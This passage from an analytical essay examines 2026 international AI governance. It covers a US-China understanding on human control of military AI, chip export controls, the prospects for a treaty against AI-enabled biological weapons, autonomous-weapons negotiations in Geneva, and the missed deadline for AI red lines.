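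China's account did not include either version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, as saying that Xi wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

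Before the summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", The Straits Times reported. Without one, he warned, each could use the same words to justify a different level of autonomy. The Shenzhen understanding has no shared definition, and the two countries have not published any agreed wording.

According to Antena 3, the Americans soon told the conference in Geneva that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in Shenzhen, but they still resisted a binding treaty. The American government was therefore willing to endorse human control as a principle in the same week that it declined to make it enforceable. Two months earlier, its delegates had helped remove the requirement for a person to check targets.

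The Shenzhen understanding could still be useful, because a public statement makes it easier for cautious officers to object to a risky system. But it serves an interest both countries already have, since neither president wants software to start a war by accident. It does not show that either country would honour a limit that put it at a disadvantage.

### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in other countries' data centres that Chinese customers could rent. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could still buy under licence.

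Washington evidently does not see limits on use as a replacement for limits on chips. It kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days before the new restrictions, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) complained that the United States was calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports, but Beijing still went ahead with the summit.

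Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, had argued that tougher export controls would not prevent cooperation on safety, and the November summit partly supports him. Critics of the controls can reply that the two governments have agreed on very little, and that China might have offered more in exchange for chips. The second point is untested because Washington has not offered such a trade. Brookings advises against offering one because it wants the dialogue to be a regular exchange of best practices rather than a negotiation.

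The November restrictions also reduce the threats available under an AI protocol. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to develop its own chips. If that continues, a threat to stop selling H200s would hardly worry a Chinese official considering a violation. But China might value the removal of the restrictions, so chips could still serve as a reward.

### The argument over a biological agreement

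An agreement against using AI to make biological weapons may be easier to reach, because a disease released by terrorists could kill people in every country. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for an international ban. Governments that agree on little else could support one for their own protection.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) considers such hopes unrealistic and sets three conditions for an agreement. First, governments must see the danger in the same way, as the Soviet Union and the United States did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Second, they must agree that they need to act, and Lewis thinks China and Russia are unwilling even to discuss the matter seriously. Third, they must keep the number of participants small, because every additional country makes agreement harder. He also warns that China might enter talks only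 to slow American companies down. In past negotiations on conventional arms, he writes, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis doubts that AI has changed the incentives much. He considers biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, because a disease may infect the attacker's own side, and better design does not remove that risk. He also worries about innocent factories, because weapons makers and brewers can use the same equipment. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan based on satellite pictures and a soil sample. Lewis describes the plant as a suspected biological weapons site, although the US government had accused it of making an ingredient for nerve gas. The case still supports his point that such evidence can mislead.

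Parts of his argument are weaker. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Japanese army's use of plague in China during the Second World War. He also overstates how easy the weapons are to make, given how many novices failed at basic laboratory work. His claim about China was out of date within a month of his article, by which time Beijing had agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and Bessent had named the spread of biological capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject.

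Other analysts expect a shared interest to produce cooperation without a treaty. In July, before Lewis wrote, Brookings proposed that Chinese and American experts exchange methods of testing models and reducing dangers, including the danger of models helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other to make a concession. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach. Brookings agrees with Lewis that governments should not expect a binding treaty, but it thinks they can do useful work in the meantime.

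Resolution 1540 is a better precedent for the optimists than anything from the AI talks. The United States, Russia and China all voted for it in 2004 because it targeted terrorists and other non-state actors, and none of the three wanted those groups to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The September 11 attacks were still recent, which fits Lewis's view that agreements follow a shock. But the resolution shows that rivals can accept a binding rule against terrorists without trusting one another.

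A large country may have reason to act even without a treaty. As an invented example, suppose a biological attack would do 10,000 units of harm, of which a large country would suffer 20% and a small one 0.1%. Suppose also that screening DNA orders costs each country 1 unit a year, and that either country's failure to screen would raise the yearly chance of an attack by half a percentage point. Screening would save the large country an average of 10 units a year, so it would be worth doing whatever other countries did. It would save the small country only 0.05 units a year, so that country would probably not screen without financial help. The example suggests that the United States and China could rely on self-interest at home but would need money or pressure to bring in everyone else.

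This also offers a way around Lewis's third condition. Two or three large countries could agree on a standard for DNA suppliers and AI models, then encourage others to adopt it by offering payments and access to their markets. Almost every country would still have to adopt it eventually, because an attacker could order DNA from any country without rules.

Open models are a harder test of the two countries' shared interest. Almost all Chinese models are open, so keeping them away from non-state actors, as Bessent wanted in May, would mean abandoning a policy that has spread them around the world. Brookings warns that Beijing would regard such a demand as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies. American policy also encourages open models. Both governments may therefore refuse to restrict open models, the measure that would do most to keep advanced models from terrorists, even if they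 sincerely fear bioterrorism.

### Why one rule might hold and the other fail

Most governments can follow a rule against using AI to make biological weapons without giving up anything they want. No government has publicly claimed a right to use AI this way. By contrast, five governments voted against even negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, and several that voted for negotiations are developing the technology.

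War also changes a government's calculation. An army that is losing ground to jamming needs drones this month that can finish an attack without a radio link, and it may not expect to survive long enough to benefit from mutual restraint. In the repeated game, a government at war gives less weight to the future. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. These democracies had kept the rule for years, but they gave it up when keeping it seemed likely to lose them territory.

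Armies can also break a rule on autonomy gradually. An officer might spend five minutes checking each target at the start of a war, spend 30 seconds a year later, and eventually approve whole lists at a time. There would be no single day on which the rule was broken, and each officer could claim to have kept control. A biological weapons programme, by contrast, requires a deliberate decision to build laboratories, recruit scientists and deceive other governments. A leader is less likely to start one without meaning to, and his subordinates will know that it is forbidden.

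The Soviet programme is an exception to this contrast, and AI could create more exceptions by helping a state make a biological agent that spared its own people. A government that secretly breaks the biological ban also looks the same as one that keeps it, so the lack of public opposition to the ban is weaker evidence than the open opposition to limits on autonomous weapons.

Some limits on autonomy could nevertheless hold. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and those that directly target people. Commanders have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, which might attack their own troops. The ban on targeting people would be much harder to maintain, because killing or disabling enemy soldiers is often the purpose of an attack. If the experts in Geneva separated the two bans, governments might accept a binding rule on unpredictable weapons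 by 2028 and leave the rule on targeting people for later.

### What smaller states stand to gain or lose

Small countries have good reason to support a ban on autonomous weapons, because few of them could win an arms race. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. A government with a small army and weak police would struggle to defend itself against such groups.

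But cheap autonomous drones could help a weak country resist a strong one. Ukraine is developing swarms of them, even though it told the Geneva conference that it was open to a new protocol. A small country that gave up such weapons while its larger neighbour kept them would lose one of the few affordable ways to slow an invasion. It would do best under a ban that also bound the neighbour, but the consensus rule has so far made that impossible.

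Smaller states also have less say over the rules than the October vote suggests. At least 65 UN members do not belong to the CCW, so they have no vote in Geneva. Antena 3 reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several non-members from the negotiations. The talks between Washington and Beijing exclude every other state. Lewis would prefer to keep it that way at first, and the evidence that small groups negotiate stronger treaties supports him. But the two powers could write a rule that suits themselves and that other states have to follow.

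Penalties would also affect countries unequally. In November, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested that countries should have to accept certain safety principles in return for access to markets. A small exporting country would find it hard to refuse, while China or the United States could retaliate or sell elsewhere. The threat of losing market access would deter the countries with the most to lose, but it would also make the protocol look as if it applied only to weaker countries.

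A ban on uses has a clear attraction for these countries because it would not restrict their access to chips. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, companies and charities help create shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools could serve the same purpose as the ozone treaty's fund if donors offered time on the chips to countries that screened DNA orders and reported misuse. A country would lose access only if it stopped doing so, and the pool's operator would already know who was using the chips.

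### The deadline for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. At the Barbados summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging them to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. Even if they followed his timetable, they would finish in late 2027.

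The Paris Call, which Macron launched on 9 November, came closest to the joint statement the campaign had hoped for. He later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI organisations had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models, and the evaluations they support would cover malicious use. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or system of sanctions. The promises concern how companies test and manage their models, and do not prohibit any particular use of AI.

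On autonomous weapons, the campaign came closer to its more modest goal, a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations. The First Committee approved a text in October, and the full Assembly could adopt it in December, when it usually votes on the committee's resolutions. The resolution would cover one of the six subjects from the campaign's workshops, but the CCW's parties have already responded to the call for negotiations with two more years of work on a document that may not be binding.

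Trump has also made a broader agreement less likely. At the summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Beijing wants the UN to have a central role in governing it. Before the summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
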